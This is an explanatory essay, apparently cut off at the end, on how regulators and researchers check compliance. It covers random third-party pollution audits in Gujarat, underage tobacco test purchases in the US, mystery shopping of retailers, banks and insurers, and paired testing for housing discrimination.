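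Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

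Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect them to. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% of the plants above the limit and only 19% in that narrow band.

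The repeat measurements also give a rough detection rate for the audits. The table covers eight air and water pollutants. Its last row divides the second row by the first, which slightly overstates the detection rate because it treats every violation the auditors reported as real.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Random auditor, central fund, repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
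| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations the auditors reported | About 35% | About 86% |

Auditors made appointments while the engineers came unannounced, so part of the gap under the old rules may come from plants that ran their filters only on audit days. This probably doesn't explain most of it, because auditors also made appointments under the new rules, and most of the gap disappeared. Plants that cleaned up for the day also wouldn't land just below the limit so regularly.

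By the second year, 15 audit firms were working under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random. This suggests that the new rules did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors, and that the firms already knew how to measure pollution.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor could still win business with a reputation for leniency. Bonuses for accuracy probably helped too, since the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of dust and soot readings just below the limit, while the engineers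 found 14% there.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

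Water pollution fell by 0.3 standard deviations overall, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Many plants were far above the limit. Plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre on a common measure of organic waste, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations in this measure would be about 60 milligrams per litre, a large improvement that would still leave the average plant at more than four times the limit.

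A regulator also needs few staff to repeat measurements. Only 34 to 42 audit firms worked in the study each year, and each covered many plants. An engineer who repeats one of an auditor's measurements gives the auditor a reason to be careful at every plant, because the auditor doesn't know which one the engineer will visit next.

### More inspections, hardly less pollution

Over the same period, the researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at a random set of plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that these plants only slightly increased their compliance and that their average emissions did not fall significantly. Yet in a 2014 draft of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite these plants for breaking pollution limits.

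The researchers blame poor targeting of the extra inspections, which had to go to plants chosen at random and so found fewer extreme polluters. The regulator normally decides where to send inspectors, and it concentrates heavily on the plants it believes to be the worst. Half of all plants get less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest may get ten.

The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme cases. A plant slightly over the pollution limit can expect a warning letter, and two warning letters a year are not much worse than one. In a 2014 draft, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. Using a model of the regulator's choices, Duflo and colleagues calculate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution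 three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Random inspections worked better in the United States than in Gujarat, probably because OSHA and California chose randomly among workplaces or industries they already knew to be dangerous. Gujarat's regulator targets its inspections aggressively but, according to Duflo and colleagues, still knows too little about which plants pollute most. Honest audits could provide that information, since auditors are already supposed to measure the pollution at these plants three times a year.

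## Shops: underage test purchases and paid mystery shoppers

Few clerks would sell cigarettes to a teenager while an official watched, so American authorities rely on test purchases to detect underage tobacco sales. Since December 2019, federal law has banned the sale of any tobacco product, including vapes and nicotine pouches, to people under 21. The FDA, which regulates tobacco, sends young buyers into shops to see whether clerks obey.

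The FDA inspected about 119,000 tobacco retailers in fiscal year 2025, according to *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, its annual report to Congress. That number probably includes visits that looked only at advertising and labels. The FDA's list has more than 300,000 retailers (FDA, 2024), so a typical shop can expect a visit every two or three years.

### One test purchase

The buyer is under 21 and works with an inspector whom the FDA has trained and commissioned. States do much of this work under contract, and private firms do it where the FDA can't reach an agreement with a state. The buyer asks for a tobacco product, and neither the buyer nor the inspector reveals who they are, according to the FDA's *The 5 Ws of Undercover Buy Compliance Check Inspections*. The shop breaks the rules if the clerk sells the product or doesn't ask for photo identification, which shops must check for any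 customer under 30.

Test programmes generally don't let buyers lie about their age, but they differ on whether buyers should carry identification. Real teenagers can lie or show a fake card, so a clerk who passes the test might still sell to them.

If the clerk sells, the FDA notifies the shop within a week, reviews the evidence and sends a warning letter for a first violation. FDA's *Advisory and Enforcement Actions Against Industry for Selling Tobacco Products* lists maximum fines that rise from $365 for a second violation within 12 months to $14,602 for a sixth within 48 months. A shop that sells to half of the underage buyers who try, and gets two visits in a year (more than most do), has a one in four chance of failing both. Its expected fine is therefore at most about $91, and it could well earn more than that from underage customers.

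Many shops don't pay their fines in full either. *FDA Must Crack Down on Retailers Selling Tobacco to Teens*, a news report on the health department inspector general's review of the programme's first decade, says that only 9% of retailers with histories of violations did. An order to stop selling tobacco is a greater threat to a shop. The FDA may seek one after five or more repeated violations in 36 months, and it issued 29 in fiscal year 2025.

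### Enforcement checks and random surveys

Newman (2026), in *Michigan sells nicotine to underage buyers at one of nation's highest rates*, calculated from FDA records that shops sold to the underage buyer in 12.8% of the agency's undercover checks between October 2025 and September 2026. The rate was 28.8% in Michigan (857 of 2,974 checks) and over 50% in Detroit.

These enforcement results don't show how often American shops in general sell to young people. FDA's *A Strategic Partnership*, an older guide to the programme, confirms that contractors don't have to visit a representative sample. The West Virginia Bureau for Behavioral Health says inspectors there choose shops from tax records and an FDA database, but also choose some because they are new or someone has complained. Buyers there succeeded in 145 of 1,911 attempts (7.6%) in the year to June 2025.

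Suppose a state has 100 careless shops that sell to 60% of underage buyers, and 900 careful ones that sell to 5%. The true average across all shops is 10.5%. If complaints lead inspectors to do half their checks at the careless shops, they will record a sales rate of 32.5%. Michigan's high rate could therefore mean that its clerks are worse than those elsewhere, that its inspectors are better at picking careless shops, or both.

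States must also run a random survey every year under a separate federal programme called Synar. SAMHSA's *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program*, from the federal agency for mental health and substance use, requires each state to draw its sample from a list that covers at least 80% of its tobacco outlets and to complete at least 90% of the planned visits. The state then has to weight the results, because some shops may have had a better chance of selection than others:

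violation rate = Σ(*yᵢ* ÷ *πᵢ*) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ *πᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if shop *i* sold to the buyer and 0 if it refused, and *πᵢ* is the shop's chance of selection. A shop with a one in ten chance of selection represents ten shops. The FDA's checks can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely a complaint or an inspector's hunch is to lead to a particular shop.

The national average in these surveys fell from 40.1% in fiscal year 1997 to 8.5% in 2011, then rose slightly to 9.6% in 2018, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. Indiana's rate was 10.5% in 2025, down from 14.5% the year before (Prevention Insights' *Tobacco product sales to underage Hoosiers hit 12-year low in 2025* (2026)), while North Carolina's was 21.9% in fiscal year 2023, according to the radio station WFAE (2024). A state whose rate exceeds 20%, allowing for a margin of error, can lose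 up to a tenth of its federal grant for preventing and treating addiction.

Choosing shops at random doesn't remove every problem. In North Dakota's latest survey, buyers succeeded in 32 of 373 attempts, or 8.6%, according to North Dakota Health and Human Services (2025). With a sample that small, chance alone could move the result by about three points either way. But the state's rate has changed by far more than that. It fell from 17.9% in 2015 to 3.5% in 2016, and rose from 5.7% in 2020 to 14.9% in 2021, according to the department's *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025*. Shops are unlikely to have changed their habits so quickly. Using different kinds of buyers could explain part of these changes, since a random sample of shops gives an unbiased rate only for the kind of buyer the state sends.

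### How the buyer changes the result

Clerks sell tobacco much more readily to older teenagers. *Preventing Smoking in Young People*, a systematic review, reports sale rates of 4% for buyers aged 13 and 30% for buyers aged 16. In a Swedish study it covers, the rate was 92% for buyers who looked older than they were and 72% for other buyers. American programmes have no common standard for buyers' ages. In focus groups for *Strengthening Tobacco 21 implementation and enforcement to reduce tobacco-related health disparities*, some officials described checks with a 15-year-old buyer, while others had switched to buyers aged 18 to 20 when the legal age rose. A state that wants to keep its grant has a reason to prefer buyers who look young.

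Lee, Gregory and colleagues (2016), in *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*, report that young people who smoked had 5.7 times the odds of a successful purchase that non-smokers had. If clerks sell to 10% of non-smokers, odds of 1 to 9, they would sell to about 39% of smokers. A programme that recruits only non-smokers would underestimate how easily young smokers can buy cigarettes.

Official checks usually involve a stranger who visits once, whereas a teenager who smokes may go to the same shop every week. To imitate such regular visits, researchers in New Jersey drew a random sample of licensed retailers and had five buyers aged 18 to 20 return to the same shops repeatedly, without an inspector. The buyers succeeded in 42.3% of 780 visits (Hrywna, Kong and colleagues, 2022, *Retailer Compliance With Tobacco 21 in New Jersey, 2019-2020*). Over the whole study, which ran until 2022, they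 succeeded in 49.5% of 2,663 attempts (Kong, Hrywna and colleagues, 2025, *Identification Checks and Underage Sales of Tobacco Products in New Jersey, 2019-2022*).

The New Jersey study shows that a realistic test can produce a very high rate, but not how much of that rate comes from familiarity, because it had no comparison group of strangers. It also covered only shops around one city, and its buyers were close to the legal age. Comparing its figures with the FDA's 12.8% therefore doesn't show that official checks miss three-quarters of the problem.

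A simple formula helps to show where the differences arise:

sale rate = (1 − *c*)*s*₀ + *cs*₁

Here *c* is the share of attempts in which the clerk asks for identification, *s*₀ is the sale rate when the clerk doesn't ask, and *s*₁ is the sale rate when the clerk does.

| | New Jersey, 2019–2022 | California, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk asked for identification (*c*) | 59% | 76% |
| Sold without asking (*s*₀) | About 99% | 70.6% |
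| Sold after asking (*s*₁) | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| Overall sale rate | 49.5% | About 19% |

The California figures come from the state's random survey, as summarised in the California Department of Public Health's *2024 STPS Factsheet* (2024), except the overall rate, which is calculated from the other three. California clerks turned away nearly three in ten of the buyers whose identification they didn't check, while New Jersey clerks turned away almost none, perhaps because California's buyers looked younger.

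In New Jersey, clerks often asked for identification and then sold anyway, either because they misread the date of birth or because they didn't care. Test purchases can't detect misreading if the buyer carries no identification. If the New Jersey clerks had refused every buyer they asked for identification, the sale rate would have been about 40%. Clerks who scanned the card electronically sold in only 3.2% of cases, though shops that use scanners may be more careful in other ways.

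Sweden has a way to run such tests without asking a minor to buy cigarettes. Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán (2022), in *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers*, sent 18-year-olds who looked younger and carried no identification to 257 outlets around Stockholm in 2017 and again in 2019. A sale to them was legal, but it showed that the clerk hadn't checked their age. Between the two rounds, six of the 13 municipalities told all retailers that checks would take place, carried them out and gave each shop its result. The researchers concluded that this reduced sales to the testers. The warning probably didn't weaken the checks, because retailers didn't know when a tester would come or who it would be.

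### What the checks cost, and the staff cuts

The FDA spent more than $430 million on inspection contracts from 2009 until the inspector general's review, according to the cigar news site halfwheel. Inspectors made over a million checks between 2010 and 2020, so each cost roughly $400, excluding the FDA's own staff, who review the evidence and pursue the fines. In fiscal year 2025 the agency spent $144 million on all its tobacco enforcement, or about $1,200 per retailer inspected. That figure overstates the cost of a check because the money also pays for factory inspections, website monitoring and seizures of illegal vapes.

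On 1 April 2025 the government laid off many of the FDA's tobacco staff, including those who issued warning letters and fines. The agency had been filing more than 100 complaints a week seeking fines from retailers, but this stopped, according to WLS-AM's *FDA looks to rehire tobacco enforcers* (2025), which relays Politico's reporting. Mitch Zeller, a former head of the FDA's tobacco centre, warned that retailers would "roll the dice and sell to minors". By 9 May the agency had also paused the checks themselves, according to *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control* (2025) by the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative.

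Any pause must have been short, or inspectors made up for it later, because the yearly number of inspections didn't fall.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers inspected | Over 117,000 | About 119,000 |
| Warning letters for underage sales | Over 12,600 | About 11,600 |
| Fines sought for underage sales | About 4,400 | About 3,400 |

The cuts seem to have harmed enforcement after the checks more than the checks themselves. Contractors could keep visiting shops, but they couldn't issue fines. If the FDA kept to its 2024 pace until the layoffs, it sought about 2,200 fines in the first half of fiscal year 2025 and 1,200 in the second. Fewer violations could explain some of the drop, but they are unlikely to explain a sudden halt in April.

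The government later withdrew layoff notices to 229 employees in stages from May 2025, and only eight notices remained in force by February 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Filing Shows FDA Rescinded 229 CTP RIF Notices* (2026).

### Mystery shoppers who work for the chain

Retail chains also send mystery shoppers into their own branches, mostly to check service. The shopper might record on a questionnaire how long the queue was, whether anyone offered help, and whether the assistant mentioned a warranty. Head office turns the answers into a score for each branch, and some chains tie managers' bonuses to it.

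The result of an underage test purchase leaves little to dispute, because the shop either sells the cigarettes or refuses. A mystery shopper has to remember dozens of details until it is safe to write them down, and some, such as friendliness, are matters of opinion. Morrison, Colman and Preston argued in *Mystery customer research* (1997) that ordinary failures of attention and memory could make these reports inaccurate.

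Even a perfectly accurate shopper sees only one visit, which may fall on a bad day. If the scores from two separate visits to the same branch have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of an average over *n* visits is

*R* = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where 1 would mean that the average ranks branches perfectly and 0 that it is all noise. With an *r* of 0.2, three visits give a reliability of 0.43, and a branch needs 16 visits to reach 0.8. Finn and Kayandé, who measured these sources of error in *Unmasking a phenomenon* (1999), concluded that the few visits chains usually pay for are too few to compare individual branches. A chain with 500 branches can still learn a lot about its average service from three visits to each, since that makes 1,500 visits in all.

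A reliable score might also measure the wrong thing. In *Do Mystery Shoppers Really Predict Customer Satisfaction and Sales Performance?* (2019), Blessing and Natter compared shoppers' scores with customers' own ratings and with sales, and found that the scores predicted neither well. A chain that wants happier customers may learn more by asking them about their visits. Mystery shopping is more useful for facts that customers wouldn't notice or report, such as whether the assistant followed a safety rule.

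Researchers have written less about how shoppers are paid. Most shoppers are freelancers who get a small flat fee per visit and a refund for what they buy, so they earn more per hour by rushing. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar problem when factories paid them less than a proper audit cost. A receipt proves that the shopper went to the shop, but not that their answers are right. Sending a second shopper doesn't prove that either, because the service may have been different the next day. A chain could test shoppers more reliably by having staff at one branch make ten agreed mistakes and counting how many each shopper reports.

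There is also little good evidence on the recognition rate in shops, the share of covert tests in which staff realise they are being tested. Recognition makes a branch look better than it is. Suppose staff offer help to 60% of ordinary customers but to every mystery shopper they recognise. If they recognise one shopper in five, the chain will record that they offered help on 68% of visits. Researchers who send undercover patients to clinics often ask the clinicians afterwards whether they noticed one, and a chain could do the same. It should also ask on days when no shopper came, to find out how often staff suspect a real customer.

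## Banks and insurers: covert customers who ask for advice

A bank's file on a customer can look correct even when the advice was bad. Suppose a woman tells her adviser that she will need her savings in three years and can't afford to lose any of them. The adviser recommends a 15-year investment and writes in the file that she is a long-term investor who accepts some risk. An inspector who reads the file will see a product that suits the customer described there. She probably won't complain for years, because she may not discover the problem until she tries to withdraw her money.

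Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives much the same reason for using mystery shoppers. In *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'*, a section of its handbook, the FCA says it is "very difficult to establish after the event" what a firm told a genuine customer. A mystery shopper hears the conversation and can present a situation where the right advice is already known.

### Portfolios that tempt the adviser

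Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained testers with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios had an obvious flaw and some had none, and correcting the flaw was not always in the adviser's interest. The table gives the reasoning behind three of the portfolios.

| What the tester owns | Good advice | What pays the adviser |
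|---|---|---|
| Investments that have recently done well | Stop chasing past returns | Encourage it, since new purchases bring fees |
| Shares in the tester's own employer | Spread the money, because a failing employer could cost the tester both job and savings | The same, if the money goes into funds with fees |
| A good spread of very cheap index funds | Leave it alone | Replace it with costlier funds |

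Advisers who merely lacked knowledge would make mistakes with all three testers. Those who followed their own interests would encourage the first, correct the second, and advise the third to change although nothing was wrong. Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers often reinforced biases that earned them money. They encouraged testers to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge more for it, even to testers who already had a cheap and well-spread portfolio.

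Some of these advisers may have believed in active funds, but the customer pays the fees either way. At 5% a year, $100,000 grows to about $265,000 in 20 years, but only to about $219,000 if an extra fee reduces the growth to 4%.

### Loans and savings accounts in Ghana, Mexico and Peru

Customers can also get poor information about much simpler products. For *Financial (Dis-)Information*, Giné and Mazer worked with regulators and consumer-protection agencies in Ghana, Mexico and Peru between 2012 and 2014. Their testers made 500 visits to ask for a loan and 399 to ask about a savings account.

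Lenders sometimes visit borrowers at home before approving a loan, so a professional tester from another town would not have progressed far in the application. For the loan visits, the researchers recruited local people on low incomes and trained them to follow a script. They continued each application until the lender refused them or asked them to sign a contract.

The researchers randomly assigned the testers to scripts. "Experienced" customers said they were comparing offers and asked about any costs that staff had not mentioned. Inexperienced ones asked only about the interest rate, and inexperienced borrowers in Mexico did not ask even about that. The researchers then calculated how much of a product's cost the staff had revealed:

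share disclosed = costs the staff mentioned ÷ total yearly cost of the product

The total came from a separate list of each institution's products and included fees that a typical low-income customer would incur, such as a penalty for one late loan payment.

Staff volunteered only 29% of the cost of everyday savings accounts and 18% of the cost of loans. The cost they volunteered did not correlate with the product's real cost, so customers who didn't ask could not tell a cheap account from an expensive one. Experienced savers did ask, and the cost staff disclosed to them had a correlation of 0.8 with the real cost.

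The results for inexperienced borrowers show most clearly how much asking matters. They learned the interest rate in 74% of cases in Peru and 83% in Ghana, where they asked about it, but in 18% in Mexico, where they did not. Differences between the countries can't explain much of this gap, because staff in all three rarely volunteered the rate on a loan.

Staff behaved similarly in Mexico, Peru and Ghana, although Mexico and Peru had laws on disclosing the cost of financial products and Ghana had no comparable consumer protection. Mexico also required banks to offer a basic account without most of the usual fees, but staff offered it in only two of the 54 visits in which testers wanted an everyday account. Half of the Mexican institutions had set the minimum balance above what the testers planned to deposit, which explains only some of the 52 visits in which staff didn't offer the account.

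Giné and Mazer later asked loan staff in Peru and Ghana what they tell customers. About three-quarters of those in Peru claimed to volunteer all the information about a product. A regulator relying on a staff survey would have thought disclosure there was good.

Competition may not solve the problem. Giné and Mazer explain why with a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Suppose a bank can afford to pay its customers an average of $10 a year on a $1,000 deposit. It advertises 2% interest, or $20, and charges a $20 fee when the balance falls too low. Half of its customers know about the fee and avoid it, so they earn $20, while the other half pay it and earn nothing. If a rival offers 1% with no fee, the informed customers stay because they would earn only $10 there, and the uninformed ones stay because they think they are earning $20. The rival attracts nobody, although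 the uninformed customers would earn $10 more with it.

Some of the findings were more encouraging. When testers asked to borrow a large amount relative to their household's income, lenders that approved the loan reduced the amount. Institutions that were not allowed to take deposits turned away every tester who tried to open an account.

The cost figures are less certain than the number of visits suggests. Staff did not name the product in more than half of the visits, and the researchers could match only 215 savings visits and 261 loan applications to a product with known terms. In Ghana they matched 18% of the savings products. The interest-rate comparison isn't affected, because it depends only on whether staff mentioned the rate.

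### Reminding Dutch bankers of their oath

Since 2015 everyone who works in the Dutch financial sector has had to swear or promise to make customers' interests central. *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2021) tested whether a reminder of this oath changes the advice customers get. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 51 professional testers visited 201 branches of two large banks.

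Every tester said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000, were thinking of borrowing the money, and had €12,000 in savings that they had no particular plans for. A Dutch institute for household budgeting recommends an emergency reserve of €3,800 for someone in this position. That leaves €8,200, enough to pay for the car. Loans cost far more than savings earn, so a good adviser would suggest using the savings.

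In a third of the visits, testers went straight to this story. In another third, they first asked what the banker's oath was for. In the rest, they first remarked that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests. Afterwards, the testers rated how strongly the adviser had recommended each option, the loan and the savings, on a scale from 0 to 6. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of branches.

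| Adviser favoured | No reminder | Asked about clients' interests | Asked about the oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan | 31 | 24 | 20 |
| Neither | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| The savings | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 67 | 67 | 67 |

Without a reminder, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. After the question about the oath, 29.9% did, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. After the question about clients' interests, 35.8% did, a difference from the group without a reminder that could well be due to chance.

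Weitzel and Kirchler infer that the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests, but their evidence is weak because the results for the two questions differ by only four branches. Nearly all of the improvement also came from advisers who became neutral. Only two more recommended the savings, so asking about the oath makes a customer less likely to hear a sales pitch but hardly more likely to get the right answer.

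The experiment tested the effect of reminding advisers about the oath, not the effect of the oath itself, which the law required all of them to have taken. Advisers may also have thought that a customer who mentioned the oath was likely to complain, or was a tester. They had little reason to fear punishment, since the body that enforces the oath covers about 87,000 bank employees and made only 21 rulings in 2019.

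Before the results were out, the researchers asked 122 Dutch policy experts, including staff of the central bank and the financial markets regulator, to predict the testers' average ratings. Of these experts, 63% expected the advice to lean towards the loan when there was no reminder. In visits to a few hundred branches, the advice leaned slightly towards the savings, though not by enough to rule out an even balance. The experts also expected both reminders to shift the average rating considerably, but neither had a measurable effect.

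### How Europe's insurance authority runs an exercise

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates national insurance regulators in the European Union. Its first joint mystery shopping exercise looked at products that combine insurance with an investment. EIOPA's *Uncovering the IBIP Sales Process* (2025) describes how regulators in eight countries agreed on common criteria so they could compare results. In each country, they covered at least two of the main sales channels, such as banks, agents and brokers.

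The shoppers played customers who disliked risk, knew little about finance and wanted to invest for 10 to 15 years. Some also wanted a sustainable investment. They went through the sales process, which sometimes took several meetings, and stopped before buying anything. They then filled in a questionnaire, and the national regulators judged whether the products offered suited the customers they had played. The shoppers made 568 visits, of which 454 counted, because the others never reached a detailed discussion of the right kind of product.

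| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Seller asked how long the shopper could keep the money invested | 74% of visits |
| Seller asked about attitude to risk and ability to bear losses | 45% of visits |
| Seller explained the costs in detail | 45% of shoppers |
| Shopper received the standard key information document | 36% of shoppers |
| Product suited at least one of the shopper's five needs | 84% of products |

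The 36% figure may understate how often sellers provide the document, because some would have handed it over later if the shopper had gone on to buy. The 84% figure greatly overstates how well the products suited the shopper, because it counts any product that met at least one of the five needs. If a product had only a 30% chance of meeting each need, independently of the others, it would still meet at least one 83% of the time. Only 29% of the products met the shopper's goal for returns, which was to keep up with 2% inflation.

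Results are easier to interpret when each visit gets a single verdict. In 2013 the British regulator, the FCA, reviewed the investment advice that banks gave to mystery shoppers. The advice was suitable in three-quarters of the tests, according to the consultancy Huntswood (2013). The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) lists poor assessment of customers' attitude to risk and failure to consider how long they wanted to invest among the main causes of bad advice.

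EIOPA's most surprising result is that sellers who asked more questions offered products that were hardly more suitable. Visits averaged 42 minutes, and longer ones didn't help either. EIOPA suggests that the sales process may need to be simpler. That could be right, since sellers may ask the required questions and then offer what they would have offered anyway. But the regulators often lacked the information to judge whether a product met a particular need, and such a rough measure could also hide a real link between asking questions and offering suitable products.

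The exercise was slow. EIOPA received the power to coordinate mystery shopping in January 2020 and launched the project in June 2023, according to EIOPA (2025). The visits ran from January to November 2024, and the results came out in June 2025, 17 months after the first visits. EIOPA published a follow-up paper in May 2026.

A second exercise will cover online sales of non-life insurance, such as car or home cover, in ten countries. EIOPA (2026) announced it in April 2026 and expects to publish results in the first half of 2027, eight to 14 months later. The first exercise took two years from launch to publication. But an insurer can rewrite a website or a chatbot's instructions in a day, so some of the results may still describe a sales process that no longer exists. To notice such changes, regulators would have to repeat a few tests every month instead of running one large campaign every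 few years.

National regulators can act faster, but they don't always use mystery shopping much. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, promised in 2010 to do more of it and then did none for at least 18 months, according to Investment Week's *FSA breaks mystery shopper promises*.

### Can a few hundred visits measure a market?

The main objection to these exercises is that they can reveal a problem but not measure how common it is. The 454 valid visits average 57 per country. Even if EIOPA had chosen sellers at random, chance could move a country's result by about 13 percentage points in either direction, or about 18 points for one of two sales channels in a country. The regulators instead chose the most important channels, which may introduce a bias that more visits would not remove. CGAP treats such results as a sign of a need for further investigation.

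The objection also applies to what shoppers report. EIOPA could not record the conversations, so its findings on what sellers asked and explained depend on the shoppers' impressions. Shoppers often believed they had received detailed advice when they had not. The regulators could tell because the shoppers had not received the written summary that several countries require with formal advice.

Some of EIOPA's conclusions need more caution for the same reason, including its claim that key information documents helped shoppers understand the products. By its figures, about 70% of the shoppers who received one said they understood the product reasonably well, compared with 58% of those who didn't receive one. But these shoppers were judging their own understanding, and sellers who hand over the document may also explain things better. A short quiz on the product's costs and risks would have been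 a better test.

When researchers assign scripts at random, they can fairly compare how staff treat different customers, even if the branches don't represent the whole market. They use the same logic to test for racial discrimination with matched pairs of customers. In the Dutch study, each tester also used all three versions of the story, so a tester who tended to give high ratings would have affected all three about equally. A regulator with a full list of branches can also choose which ones to visit at random, so that they are more likely to represent the market.

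Recordings can reveal what testers misremember. In Mexico and Ghana, Giné and Mazer's testers carried hidden recorders, and the researchers checked the questionnaires against the audio. In Peru recording was not feasible, so a supervisor waited outside the branch during 15% of visits. The supervisor could confirm that a visit took place but not what anyone said. Online sales should be easier to document, because a tester can save every page and message.

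The regulator can then visit the firm. Samuel's *A sorry tale* describes an earlier British review of independent financial advisers that combined 50 mystery shops with 55 visits to firms. Only 14 of the 50 firms that shoppers tested showed significant signs of treating customers fairly. During a visit, an inspector can ask for the file on the mystery shopper and compare it with the recording. If the shopper said three years and the file records 15, the inspector has evidence that the adviser kept a false record.

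This comparison could also help a regulator estimate how common bad advice is. Suppose recordings reveal bad advice in 120 covert tests, but the firms' files show it in only 30 of them, or a quarter. If inspectors then read a large random sample of genuine customers' files and find bad advice in 5%, the true rate is probably around 20%. Allowing for chance in the 120 cases, it could be anywhere from about 15% to 29%. With only 12 such cases, three of them visible in the files, the range would be roughly 9% to 90%. The method also assumes that advisers keep equally misleading files on testers and genuine customers, so the regulator should request the testers' files along with many others to keep firms from learning who the testers were.

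## Discrimination tests in housing and hiring

A landlord tells a Black woman that the flat she rang about has been taken, which may be true. She doesn't know what the landlord told the next caller, so she can seldom prove discrimination and may not even suspect it. The landlord's files won't help much, since they may show only that somebody else moved in.

If a white caller hears an hour later that the flat is still free, the refusal looks very different. In a paired test, two testers matched on everything but one trait, such as race, make the same request, and the organisers compare how the landlord treats them. Scholars and community groups began testing American landlords this way in the 1950s, according to Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*

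### How a paired test works

The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, has supervised more than 13,000 paired tests since 2011. *Fair Housing Testing* (Aranda and Sewell, 2015) describes how it prepares the testers. People who work in the housing industry, or have close family who do, may not take part. Testers also sign a confidentiality agreement, because landlords who heard about the tests might behave better for a while or try to spot the testers. Coordinators pair people of the same sex and similar age, and try to match personalities, so that an outgoing tester doesn't work with a shy one. Training takes five to six hours, followed by a complete practice test. Some people drop out at this point because they dislike pretending to be someone else.

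For each test, the organisers pick an advertised home at random and give both testers an income, a job and a household that would qualify them for it. In the national studies, the minority tester gets a slightly higher income, so money can't explain worse treatment. The testers contact the agent separately and visit at different times, usually in random order. Both ask about the advertised home and anything similar. They don't contact each other during the test, and each fills in a separate form, including how many homes the agent mentioned and showed. A coordinator then goes through the form with each tester.

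Testers in the 1989 and 2000 national studies knew that they were looking for discrimination, which could have influenced their reports. The organisers told them partly to prepare them for what might happen. In 1989 one agent watched a Black tester arrive, then jumped into a car and drove off. Knowing the purpose probably matters little when testers count flats, but it could affect their opinion of whether an agent was helpful.

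### The 2012 national study

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has paid for four national studies of this kind, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on the latest, which included more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents almost always agreed to meet minority testers and told them about at least one home. But they mentioned and showed fewer homes to testers from most minority groups than to equally qualified white testers.

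| Tester, compared with a white partner | Homes the agent mentioned | Homes the agent showed |
|---|---|---|
| Black renter | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renter | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renter | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyer | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Few of the people affected would have noticed the discrimination, because a Black renter who hears about two flats doesn't know that the agent told a white renter about three. In 1977, agents often told Black testers that an advertised home was no longer available when white testers could still get it. That has since become much rarer, but the gap in the number of houses shown to Black and white buyers has hardly changed. Turner and colleagues therefore advised HUD not to rely mainly on complaints, and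 to encourage the local groups it funds to do more tests.

The study probably understates discrimination. Its testers were plainly well qualified, and other research suggests that agents discriminate more against people who only just qualify. The tests also stopped before anyone applied for a tenancy or a mortgage. Finally, coders who listened to recordings and looked at photographs mistook some minority testers for white, and agents treated those testers better than the other minority testers.

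Landlords who discriminate may also avoid the big advertising sites from which the researchers drew their sample. Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, could only partly check for this. They gave more weight to tests in districts where more homes had changed hands, and the results barely changed. This check doesn't cover landlords who never advertise.

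### Gross and net measures

Two testers can get different answers even when no one discriminates. Someone may rent the last flat between their visits, or the second tester may meet a colleague who knows the building less well. In the 2012 rental tests, agents mentioned more homes to the white tester in 27.5% of Black–white pairs, more to the Black tester in 18.5%, and the same number to both in the rest.

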